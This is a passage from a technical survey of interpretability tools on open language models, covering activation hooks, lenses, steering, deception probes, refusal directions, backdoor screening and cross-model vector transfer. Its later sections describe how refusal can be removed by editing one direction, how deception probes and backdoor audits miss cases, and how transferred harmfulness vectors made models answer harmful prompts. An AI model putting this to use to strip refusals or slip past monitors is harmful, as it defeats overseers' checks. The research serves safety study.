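Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise a second time, after each sublayer:

`x_next = x + norm_post(sublayer(norm_pre(x)))`

A hook on Gemma's attention module returns the vector before this second normalisation, not the vector that is added to the stream. Doubling the vector at that point has no effect, because the second normalisation undoes it. A layer's input, attention output and feed-forward output add up to the layer's output only if the hooks come after the second normalisation. The names in Hugging Face's code make this easy to get wrong, because `post_attention_layernorm` normalises the feed-forward sublayer's input in LLaMA but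 attention's output in Gemma 2.

### Massive activations

In most of these models, a few coordinates of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations, where "activation" means a single number, not a whole vector. A coordinate qualifies if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short prompt produces about 40,000 numbers at each layer of that model, and at most four are massive, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533.

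Sun and colleagues found that massive activations hardly change with the input and work like a constant built into the model. When they replaced these values with their averages, Llama 2 7B performed as well as before. When they set just four of them to zero, its performance collapsed. Later layers also give much of their attention to the tokens that carry these values, so a large attention weight on the first token may have little to do with that token's meaning.

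*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zeroing test on more model families and measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recorded how large the activation values get in newer models. The table combines results from the three studies.

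| Model | Tokens with massive activations | Example of size | Perplexity before and after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | First token | – | Almost unchanged |
| Llama 2 7B | First token, first full stop or newline | 2,600 | 5.1 → 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" | – | 5.0 → 26 million |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Every token (from a fourth study, discussed below) | 13,000 | – |
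| Gemma 2 2B | Only when the prompt has a start-of-text token | 3,000 | 8.1 → 102 |
| Gemma 3 4B | First token, punctuation, some ordinary words | 246,000 | 6.9 → 172 |

An activation's size doesn't predict how much the model depends on it. Zeroing the massive activations of Gemma 3 12B raised its perplexity only from 5.49 to 5.52, and Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that distinguishes cases where zeroing is harmless from cases where it is harmful.

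Studies also disagree about which tokens have massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them at every token in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, while Owen and colleagues found them only at certain tokens in Gemma 3. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Gemma 2 27B has large values at all tokens, but the 2B and 9B models have them only when the prompt includes the start-of-text token. The studies may disagree partly because they define "massive" differently.

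A researcher also can't assume that a new version of a model resembles the old one. Chen and colleagues measured a peak activation of 35,328 in Qwen3 32B, but peaks in the hundreds to low thousands across the Qwen3.5 models. In Gemma, the peak rose in newer versions, reaching 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Chat training changed the peak much less, from 13,248 to 13,312 in Qwen2.5 7B.

### How a few large numbers distort a reading

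Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Take two vectors that share one coordinate of size m, and whose remaining coordinates have length r and are perpendicular. Then:

`cosine = m² / (m² + r²)`

With Llama-like values of m = 2,600 and r = 20, the cosine is 0.99994, even though the two vectors have nothing in common outside that one coordinate.

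A very large activation on one token also distorts averages. Suppose the first token has the value 2,600 at one coordinate, every other token has zero there, and a researcher averages over all tokens in each prompt. The average at that coordinate is 260 for a 10-token prompt and 130 for a 20-token prompt. If the positive prompts are the short ones, the difference of means at that coordinate is 130, which reflects only prompt length and outweighs everything else in the vector.

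Reading only the last token doesn't always avoid this. In a one-sentence prompt such as "Paris is in France.", the last token is also the first full stop, which carries massive activations in Llama 2 7B. Sun and colleagues measured a standard deviation across prompts of 141 for the largest value. With 100 prompts in each class, chance alone would produce a difference of about 20 between the class means on that coordinate, as large as the rest of the vector in this example.

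A probe trained on raw activations can also favour a very large coordinate over more informative ones. Most training methods penalise large weights, and a coordinate thousands of times larger than the others needs only a tiny weight to affect the prediction. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread before training removes this advantage.

Researchers can leave the first token out of averages, use the median norm of the residual stream instead of the mean, and drop the massive coordinates from a saved copy before computing cosines. Zeroing those coordinates in the running model, however, can affect its predictions, as the perplexities for LLaMA and Mistral show. Prompts for Gemma should include the start-of-text token, because Owen and colleagues found that every Gemma model they tested predicted text worse without it.

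Gemma 3's activations can exceed about 65,500, the largest value the 16-bit format float16 can represent, so Owen and colleagues had to run the model in 32-bit arithmetic. A hook that converts these activations to float16 to save disk space may store infinities.

### Why the logit lens reads some models better than others

The logit lens works to the extent that directions at an earlier layer already mean what they will mean at the last layer. The final normalisation has a learned scale suited to the last layer's vectors, and earlier vectors can have a different average and different large coordinates. Earlier layers may also store information along directions that later layers convert into word predictions.

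The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned correction for each layer:

`softmax(norm(A h + b) W_U)`

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. A can correct rotation and stretching, and b can correct a constant offset. But this training objective also means that a tuned lens can learn to predict an answer that the model hasn't yet computed.

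*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared the two lenses on questions with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens gave the right answer to 26% of the geography questions and the tuned lens to 70%. Across question types, the tuned lens made answers readable two to five layers earlier.

One of Billa's results probably reflects a software fault. At the last layer of a small Qwen model, the logit lens answered 0.2% of the geography questions correctly, and the tuned lens raised this to 58%. Billa blames a mismatch in normalisation. But at the last layer the logit lens is the model's own output step, so it should match the model's accuracy exactly. The cause may be that Hugging Face stores the last hidden state after the final normalisation, so the lens normalises it twice. Gemma 2 2B shows a similar gap. The model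 answered 60% of the geography questions correctly, while the lens at its last layer answered 28%.

Models also differ in whether they use the same matrix for input embeddings and output. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SmolLM3 3B, which shares the matrix, with OLMo3 7B, which doesn't. The logit lens, applied to the embedding, returned the input word at most positions in SmolLM3 and almost never in OLMo3. GPT-2 and Gemma also share the matrix, so an early reading in them that repeats the input may give no information about what the model will predict.

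Gu and colleagues also found a limit that tuning can't remove. They computed the direction in which a small change to the stream would most raise a given word's final score. This direction depends on the context, because later layers combine the vector with earlier tokens, but a lens has only one direction per word at each layer. Halfway through the two models, the best possible fixed direction would have an average cosine of only 0.30 to 0.35 with the true ones. They didn't test any of the five families in this comparison, but the argument applies to any model whose later layers use context in this way.

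### Choosing a layer

Billa used the logit lens to predict where steering would work. For each type of question, Billa chose one target answer, such as "9" for arithmetic, and subtracted the mean activation on prompts with other answers from the mean activation on prompts with that answer. Billa then added the resulting vector to the activations on the other prompts, one layer at a time, and measured how much the target's probability rose.

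On Gemma 2 2B, the layer where the logit lens was most accurate was also the best or nearly the best layer for steering on four of five question types. For the fifth, geography, the logit lens was most accurate at the last layer, where steering had only 0.1% of the effect it had at the best layer. The tuned lens identified the best layer for geography but worse layers than the logit lens for the other four types. The logit lens may be better for choosing a steering layer because, like steering, it works through the model's unmodified output step.

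The lens started working at a similar relative depth in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It read almost no answers in the first 70% to 80% of the layers, and accuracy then rose sharply. Accuracy peaked at layers 23 to 25 of 26 in Gemma, 25 to 31 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and 25 or 26 of 28 in Qwen (counting from 0). When Billa tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris in Gemma 2 2B, steering at layer 22 worked, but steering at the middle layer, a common rule of thumb, had no effect.

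However, the right layer to edit depends on what the researcher wants to change. Billa measured the probability of one next token, which favours late layers because they are close to the output. Editing the middle layer worked for changing refusal in Llama 3.2 1B.

Whether an edit works at a given layer also depends on which token the researcher edits. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B lists of countries and capitals to complete. Replacing one country with another at the country's own token could change the answer only up to about layer 21 of 34, because later tokens had picked up the information by then. Pushing the last token towards a different capital worked on at least 90% of prompts from layer 7 onwards.

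Steering strength may explain part of the contrast with Billa's result on Gemma 2. Zahedi and colleagues added a vector of the same length as the residual stream vector, which rotates the stream vector by 45 degrees if the two are perpendicular. Billa added the difference of means without rescaling it. The studies also used different directions. Even so, a null result at one layer and one strength doesn't rule out steering at that layer.

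### Choosing a strength

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran the same steering procedure on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then tried to restore the correct behaviour by adding a vector at the last token. They built the vector by averaging the output of selected attention heads (three in Qwen, one in Llama) over prompts with correct examples. For each model, they chose the task, layer and strength on separate prompts.

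| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Present to past tense | English to Spanish |
| Layer | 7 of 28 | 8 of 32 |
| Norm of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Typical natural change in the activation | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Steering vector relative to natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect of steering | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Effect of a random vector of the same norm | 0.18 | −0.32 |
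| Effect of another task's vector at the same norm | 0.67 | −0.03 |

The natural change is the distance between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts. An effect of 1 equals the gain from patching in the correct-prompt activations at that layer and every later one.

Both layers are a quarter of the way through their models, but the norms differ by a factor of ten. Using Llama's norm of 20 in Qwen would add about 7 times Qwen's natural change instead of 77, and using Qwen's norm in Llama would add about 270 times Llama's natural change instead of 26. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to the size of the natural change, the effect almost vanished in both models.

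The specificity controls differ even more than the norms. In Llama, only the vector built for the task worked, but in Qwen a vector built for a different task worked at least as well. Successful steering in Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents the past tense. The two models had different tasks, so the contrast may come from the tasks rather than the architectures. Shih and colleagues also tested only one setting per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

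### Which settings carry over

Relative depth is a reasonable starting point when the behaviour and the edited token stay the same. For example, layer 24 of 32 in Llama suggests layer 21 of 28 in Qwen, and a search should cover several layers on either side. Billa's results on four model families support this for one-token answers, but they don't support reusing a depth for a different behaviour.

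Strength should never carry over as a raw α. A better starting point is a share of the stream's norm at the chosen layer and token:

`h' = h + s · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖`

The same s turns the stream by the same angle in both models if v is perpendicular to the stream in each. The formula corrects for stream size but not for how strongly later layers respond to the turn. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for relative depth. Zahedi and colleagues sized their pushes this way in only one model, and Shih and colleagues compared their vectors with natural changes rather than with the stream's norm. At tokens with massive activations, ‖h‖ can be a hundred times larger than elsewhere, so the median norm over ordinary tokens is a safer basis there.

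A small model can also help choose which concepts to steer. Billa built 25 controlled two-answer tasks and found that lens accuracy on Gemma 2 2B predicted how well steering worked on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Part of each correlation comes from easy cases, where the lens can't read a concept at all and steering it also tends to fail.

Even with a good starting point, researchers should try several layers and steering strengths on the new model and repeat the specificity controls. The controls should include vectors built for other tasks, because in Qwen, using only a random vector as the control would have made the steering look far more specific than it was.

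## What safety tools have been built on this access, and how well do they work inside one model?

Researchers have used hooks to build probes for detecting lies and harmful requests, steering vectors that make a model refuse more or less often, and models that translate activations into words. They also use hooks to screen fine-tuned models for hidden changes. Most of these tools work well on data similar to what they were built with, but much worse on new kinds of lies, at low false-alarm rates, or in agent tasks.

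### Probes for deception

To build a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers from a model, save the residual stream activations at each answer's tokens, and train a linear classifier on their averages. The probe takes little compute to run and could detect a lie that can't be identified from the text alone.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments that Llama and Qwen models wrote about factual questions. Accuracy was no better than chance in models with 1.5B parameters, 70% to 80% in those above 7B, and over 90% in versions trained to reason step by step. By removing each probe's direction from the activations and searching for another that worked, they found 20 directions in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14B one. Because so many directions separate the same examples, good accuracy on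 them doesn't show which directions will work on a new kind of lie.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. In one of the benchmark's seven datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. A standard probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors tend to fail on lies that nobody could spot from the transcript alone, and these denials are an example.

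The same dataset can also make a detector look better than it is. Nearly all of its lies are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial scores 0.916 without reading any activations. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers from Llama, all worded "I do not know the answer." They first tried directions computed as the difference between mean activations for deceptive and honest role-played characters. At the middle layer of Llama and Qwen, these did no better than random directions.

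A direction aimed at knowledge worked better. It was the difference in mean activations between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, narrowly separated them in a third, and failed in the fourth.

A detector can also have a high AUROC but miss most deception when its threshold is set to raise few false alarms, as it must be if it checks every answer. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of honest answers, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false claims by tool-using agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%, which still means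 10,000 false alarms per million neutral turns.

More varied training data may help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on several domains together did about as well as the best single-domain probes, though this result applies only to domains in the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which tested Gemma 2 9B probes on ten deception datasets, recommends separate probes for particular kinds of deception.

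### Why an accurate probe can pick a direction the model doesn't use

As with the truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, a probe's direction may have little effect on the model's answers. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens when researchers fit a linear probe to predict a number. They describe the activations by their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data varies along each. The probe's weight on each component is:

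`w = covariance with the target / (variance of the component + λ/n)`

Here n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one component, which the model uses, has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target. Another, which the model doesn't use, has variance 0.000001 and, by chance, covariance 0.00001 with the target. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused component. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.00001.

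Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B uses the directions that probes find, using 8,000 prompts and probes that predict a person's year of birth. They ran the model on a prompt about someone born in the 1980s, for example, and swapped the activation's component along the probe's direction into a run about someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the 1980s. The unpenalised probe had the lowest error on the data used to fit it, but swapping its component worked no better than doing nothing. The best penalised probe had almost four times the reading error, yet it roughly halved the error after the swap, from 13.7 to 7.1. A direction trained to make the swap work reached 6.4.

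Testing the probe on fresh data doesn't always expose the problem. It did in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unpenalised probe predicted fresh data better than the penalised one, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work, not by the probe's accuracy. Their theory covers probes that predict a continuous quantity, whereas most safety probes are yes-or-no classifiers, and they tested only one language model.

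A probe meant to supply a steering vector has to find a direction that the model uses, while a monitor can rely on any direction that keeps tracking the property. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one direction largely governed refusal across many open chat models. They computed it as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. As *Minionese* (2026) summarises the result, changing activations along this direction could make a model refuse harmless requests or stop refusing harmful ones. Anyone with a model's weights can therefore use the finding to weaken its refusals, so a developer who releases weights can't rely on refusal training alone to prevent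 misuse.

Later research found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, and any direction inside a cone affects refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

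Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. It refused more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones, until it refused almost everything. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. Some led the model to cite a policy, others to ask for missing information or deflect. Refusal steering is limited as a safety tool because it doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

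Joad and colleagues also found that suppressing the direction for safety refusals left 30% to 50% of refusals in place on prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, so these refusals must depend partly on something else. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction accounts for refusal at all in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The difference may come from training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove.

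Recognising harm and refusing are also partly separate. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its refusals) succeeds. A probe on the harmfulness direction might therefore catch attacks that the model fails to refuse.

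### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can often change a model's behaviour simply by prompting it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and tried to make the models work each concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

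| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering towards it (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the model far better than the other methods did. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which fits Emneby and colleagues' warning about accurate probes.

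Several papers have since narrowed or closed the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose sparse autoencoder features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled their steering scores. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tuned the steering strength separately for each feature and reported that such features can beat simple baselines.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied how prompts change activations. They found that a prompt shifts some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They replaced the fixed strength with one computed from the activation itself:

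`h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v`

They trained w, b and v to imitate the effect of a prompt. A-PSR, the version that steers at every layer, scored 0.871 on AxBench's layer-20 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting. On the 9B model, A-PSR scored 1.120 and prompting scored 1.075.

That lead shrinks once side effects count. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two models, using 15 measures that include knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method produced more of the target concept than prompting without also causing more damage overall. Their results for Gemma 2 2B on English prompts show the trade-off, again with each score on a 0-to-2 scale:

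| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Difference-of-means steering added the concept about as well with prompts in four other languages, but its losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled.

These benchmarks give little direct evidence about safety behaviours. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench took its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very narrow. Developers can also combine prompting and steering. On a test of formatting instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 85.7% with prompting alone to 93.1% with both, and the output lost almost no coherence.

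### How to test whether a steering effect is specific

The usual specificity control compares a steering vector with a random vector of the same length, but two equally long vectors can disrupt a model to very different degrees. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) sets out a stricter comparison, which adjusts each vector's strength until all the vectors change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions).

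They tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B. It shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits on average. They compared it with 320 vectors from each of three null families, which are sets of control vectors built in different ways:

| Null family | How each vector is built | Effect exceeded by 5% of vectors | Vectors that beat the real one | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
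|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| PCA subspace | Random mix of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | Same prompt pairs as the real vector, with "positive" and "negative" swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

At the 1% threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance, the vector's average effect passed against the first two families of control vectors but failed against the third, the sign-randomised vectors. But this third control is flawed because many of its vectors closely resemble the real one. If every pair of prompts gave exactly the same difference vector, swapping labels would only change its length or reverse it. All four vectors that beat the real one had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

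The isotropic control, which uses random directions, is too easy to beat. Random directions produced 26% of the real vector's effect on average, while control vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one produced 73%. Beating random directions therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the researcher has found the right one. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely each control vector resembles the real one. They also checked that a vector can pass all their tests, and one that switches English text to French passed them in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

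Another of their checks, which needs no control vectors, uses 64 facts, each written into two prompts, one where the user gets the fact wrong and one where the user gets it right. A vector that makes the model more truthful should improve its answers to the first kind of prompt without worsening its answers to the second. They scored two models in two ways each, and steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong. It also lowered three of the four scores when the user was right, which suggests that steering made the models more likely to disagree with the user, not more truthful.

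The conclusion also depended on how the answers were scored. Qwen had the only good result on these automatic scores, but when three people rated the models' free-text answers, only DeepSeek clearly corrected more errors. It gave the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and it did no worse when the user was right.

### When a vector built on chat prompts is used in agent tasks

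Researchers usually choose a steering strength by testing on single chat questions, but many models now work as agents, with tool descriptions, formatting rules and long transcripts in their input. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested the same steering vectors in both settings at a range of strengths and estimated the strength that produces half of the maximum effect for each model. The table shows the results for vectors that increase refusal.

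| Model | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength in agent tasks | Agent strength as a share of chat strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% (no clear difference) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

The vectors still worked in agent tasks, with nearly the same estimated maximum effect as in chat. But a strength tuned in chat would be too weak for Llama and too strong for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma. Pinto excluded a fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, from this comparison because its agent responses became incoherent at high strengths.

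Testing a steering vector at only one strength can give the wrong answer about whether it transfers from chat to agent tasks. In Llama, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength, so the same vector could appear almost useless in agent tasks or slightly more powerful there than in chat. A developer who plans to steer an agent should therefore test several strengths on agent tasks.

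### Models that describe activations in words

Researchers using probes and steering vectors must decide in advance what to look for, but a natural language autoencoder can describe an activation without that choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the method as two language models trained together. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of it in English. The reconstructor receives only the description and reconstructs the activation as ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance between the two, ‖h − ĥ‖², so the description has to carry information about the activation.

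Researchers hope to recover information that a model encodes but doesn't include in its output. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of Qwen3 8B's activations reveal an essay writer's native language, which a chat assistant probably hasn't learned to mention unprompted.

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared an autoencoder with their own model, the MAEM. The autoencoder describes a direction, while the MAEM writes a passage that should activate the direction strongly when the original model reads it. They built steering vectors for 334 AxBench concepts in Qwen3.6 27B, gave each method only the vector, and asked a judge model to pick the concept out of ten from the resulting text. The judge was right for 95.8% of vectors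 with the MAEM's passages, 92.8% with the autoencoder's descriptions, and 61.4% with the best matches from a large collection of ordinary text.

The main weakness of descriptions is that the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, may fill gaps with plausible guesses or learn to reconstruct the words around the activation, which researchers can already read. A MAEM's passages are easier to check, because anyone can run them through the original model and measure how strongly they activate the direction. But this doesn't show what the direction does in the model. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues used the passages to label sparse autoencoder features automatically, the labels were worse than those based on ordinary text.

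### Screening fine-tuned models for hidden changes

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may want to know whether the fine-tuning added anything undisclosed. If the original model is also available, they can run both on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves recognisable signs in this difference.

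Researchers often test such methods on Taboo models, which they fine-tune to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder to describe how the activations of Taboo models differ from those of the original models. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

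Even without subtracting, an autoencoder trained on the original model can be useful on a fine-tuned copy. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied such autoencoders to 12 Taboo models, one for each pairing of four original models with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. The prompts used to elicit the secret contained none of these words, so the autoencoders weren't copying them from the prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the secret word still has to pick it out from everything else in the descriptions.

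Backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, are harder to find. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 simple ones, each through a small weight change that reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another. When they gave the MAEM the direction that each change reads, 69% of its passages named the trigger if it was an ordinary topic such as Norway or violins. The researcher has to know which way the direction points to get that result, and the figure falls to 35% when the passages cover both ways. If the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the passages named it. An attacker could choose such a code, so finding no trigger this way doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

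## Can a direction found in one model be used in another?

Each probe and steering vector in the previous section was built for one model, usually from labelled examples. Researchers can often reuse such a tool in a second model, even one from another family, if they first fit a linear map between the two models' activations. How well the tool then works depends mainly on the prompts used to fit the map.

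### Why copying a vector fails

As explained in the section on model differences, a vector must have the same width as the residual stream it is added to, and separately trained models use different coordinates even when their widths match.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tried copying vectors between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same width. One vector was for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They gave Llama 3.1 questions with two possible answers and measured the average probability of the corrigible one:

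| Vector added to Llama 3.1 8B | Probability of the corrigible answer |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Llama 3.1's own | 90% |
| Llama 2's, copied directly | 48% |
| Llama 2's, passed through a fitted map | 91% |

48% is about what guessing between two answers would give. The copied vector seems to have disrupted the model's preferences without steering them in any particular direction.

### How to fit a map and use it

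To fit a map, researchers run both models on the same prompts and save one activation per prompt from each, usually at the last token. Call the source model's activations x and the target model's y. Ridge regression finds the matrix W and the offset b that best predict y from x, with a penalty λ on large weights:

```
minimise   Σ ‖y − (W x + b)‖²  +  λ ‖W‖²
```

Predicting each coordinate of y requires fitting thousands of weights, often from only a few thousand prompts. Without the penalty, the map could fail on new prompts, as the unpenalised probe on Llama 2 7B did. The prompts need no labels because the regression uses only the two sets of activations.

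A steering vector v from the source becomes Wv in the target. The offset drops out because a direction is a difference between activations:

`(W x₁ + b) − (W x₂ + b) = W (x₁ − x₂)`

If v is the difference between two means, Wv is exactly the difference between those means after mapping. The researcher then rescales Wv to a length that suits the target model.

A probe's weights have to be converted differently from a steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a probe turns an activation into a score, so using it on the target model requires converting the target's activations into the source's coordinates. This takes a second map M, fitted from the target back to the source, and the converted probe is Mᵀw, where w is the original probe's weights. Suppose the two models differ only in that the target's first coordinate is ten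 times larger. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because it has to undo the stretching to give the same score. The two results would be the same only if the models differed by a pure rotation.

Sadeghi and Becker used maps fitted on neutral text to transfer truthfulness and sentiment directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance performance. The transferred steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

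Some researchers restrict the map to a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses one to carry vectors for individual words between models, and concludes that the models agree approximately up to a rotation. But when Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted rotations to whole activations in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, the predictions were worse than always guessing the target model's average activation. A constant offset between the models may explain the difference. The word vectors were centred before fitting, which removes any such offset, but the whole activations still included it.

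### From one family to several

Huang and colleagues transferred vectors for 11 concepts between Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of test prompts. Steering with a harmfulness vector from another model raised the share to between 88% and 98%, about the same as with a model's own vector. For these tests, they fitted the maps that convert vectors between models on the same texts they used to find the vector. When they fitted the maps on texts about a different concept, the share ranged from 32% to 94%, which is early evidence that the choice of texts matters.

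In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used maps between models' activations to transfer steering vectors for two safety tasks, removing backdoors and making a model refuse harmful prompts. They used small models to steer larger ones, working with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They also fitted maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which let them switch the model between two behaviours while it ran. Their maps were mostly non-linear autoencoders, trained on the same data as the steering vectors. Their results with linear maps were mixed.

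Soon afterwards, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, got a linear map to work on general text. They fitted it between Gemma 2 2B and 9B using ten million tokens of web text and, for the chat versions, real user conversations. A vector from either model that suppressed refusals had about the same effect in the other model as a native one. The evidence is thin, at 15 sampled answers per steering strength, and comes from two models that share a family and a tokenizer. (Their formula for the carried vector also adds the offset b, which a difference between activations shouldn't contain.)

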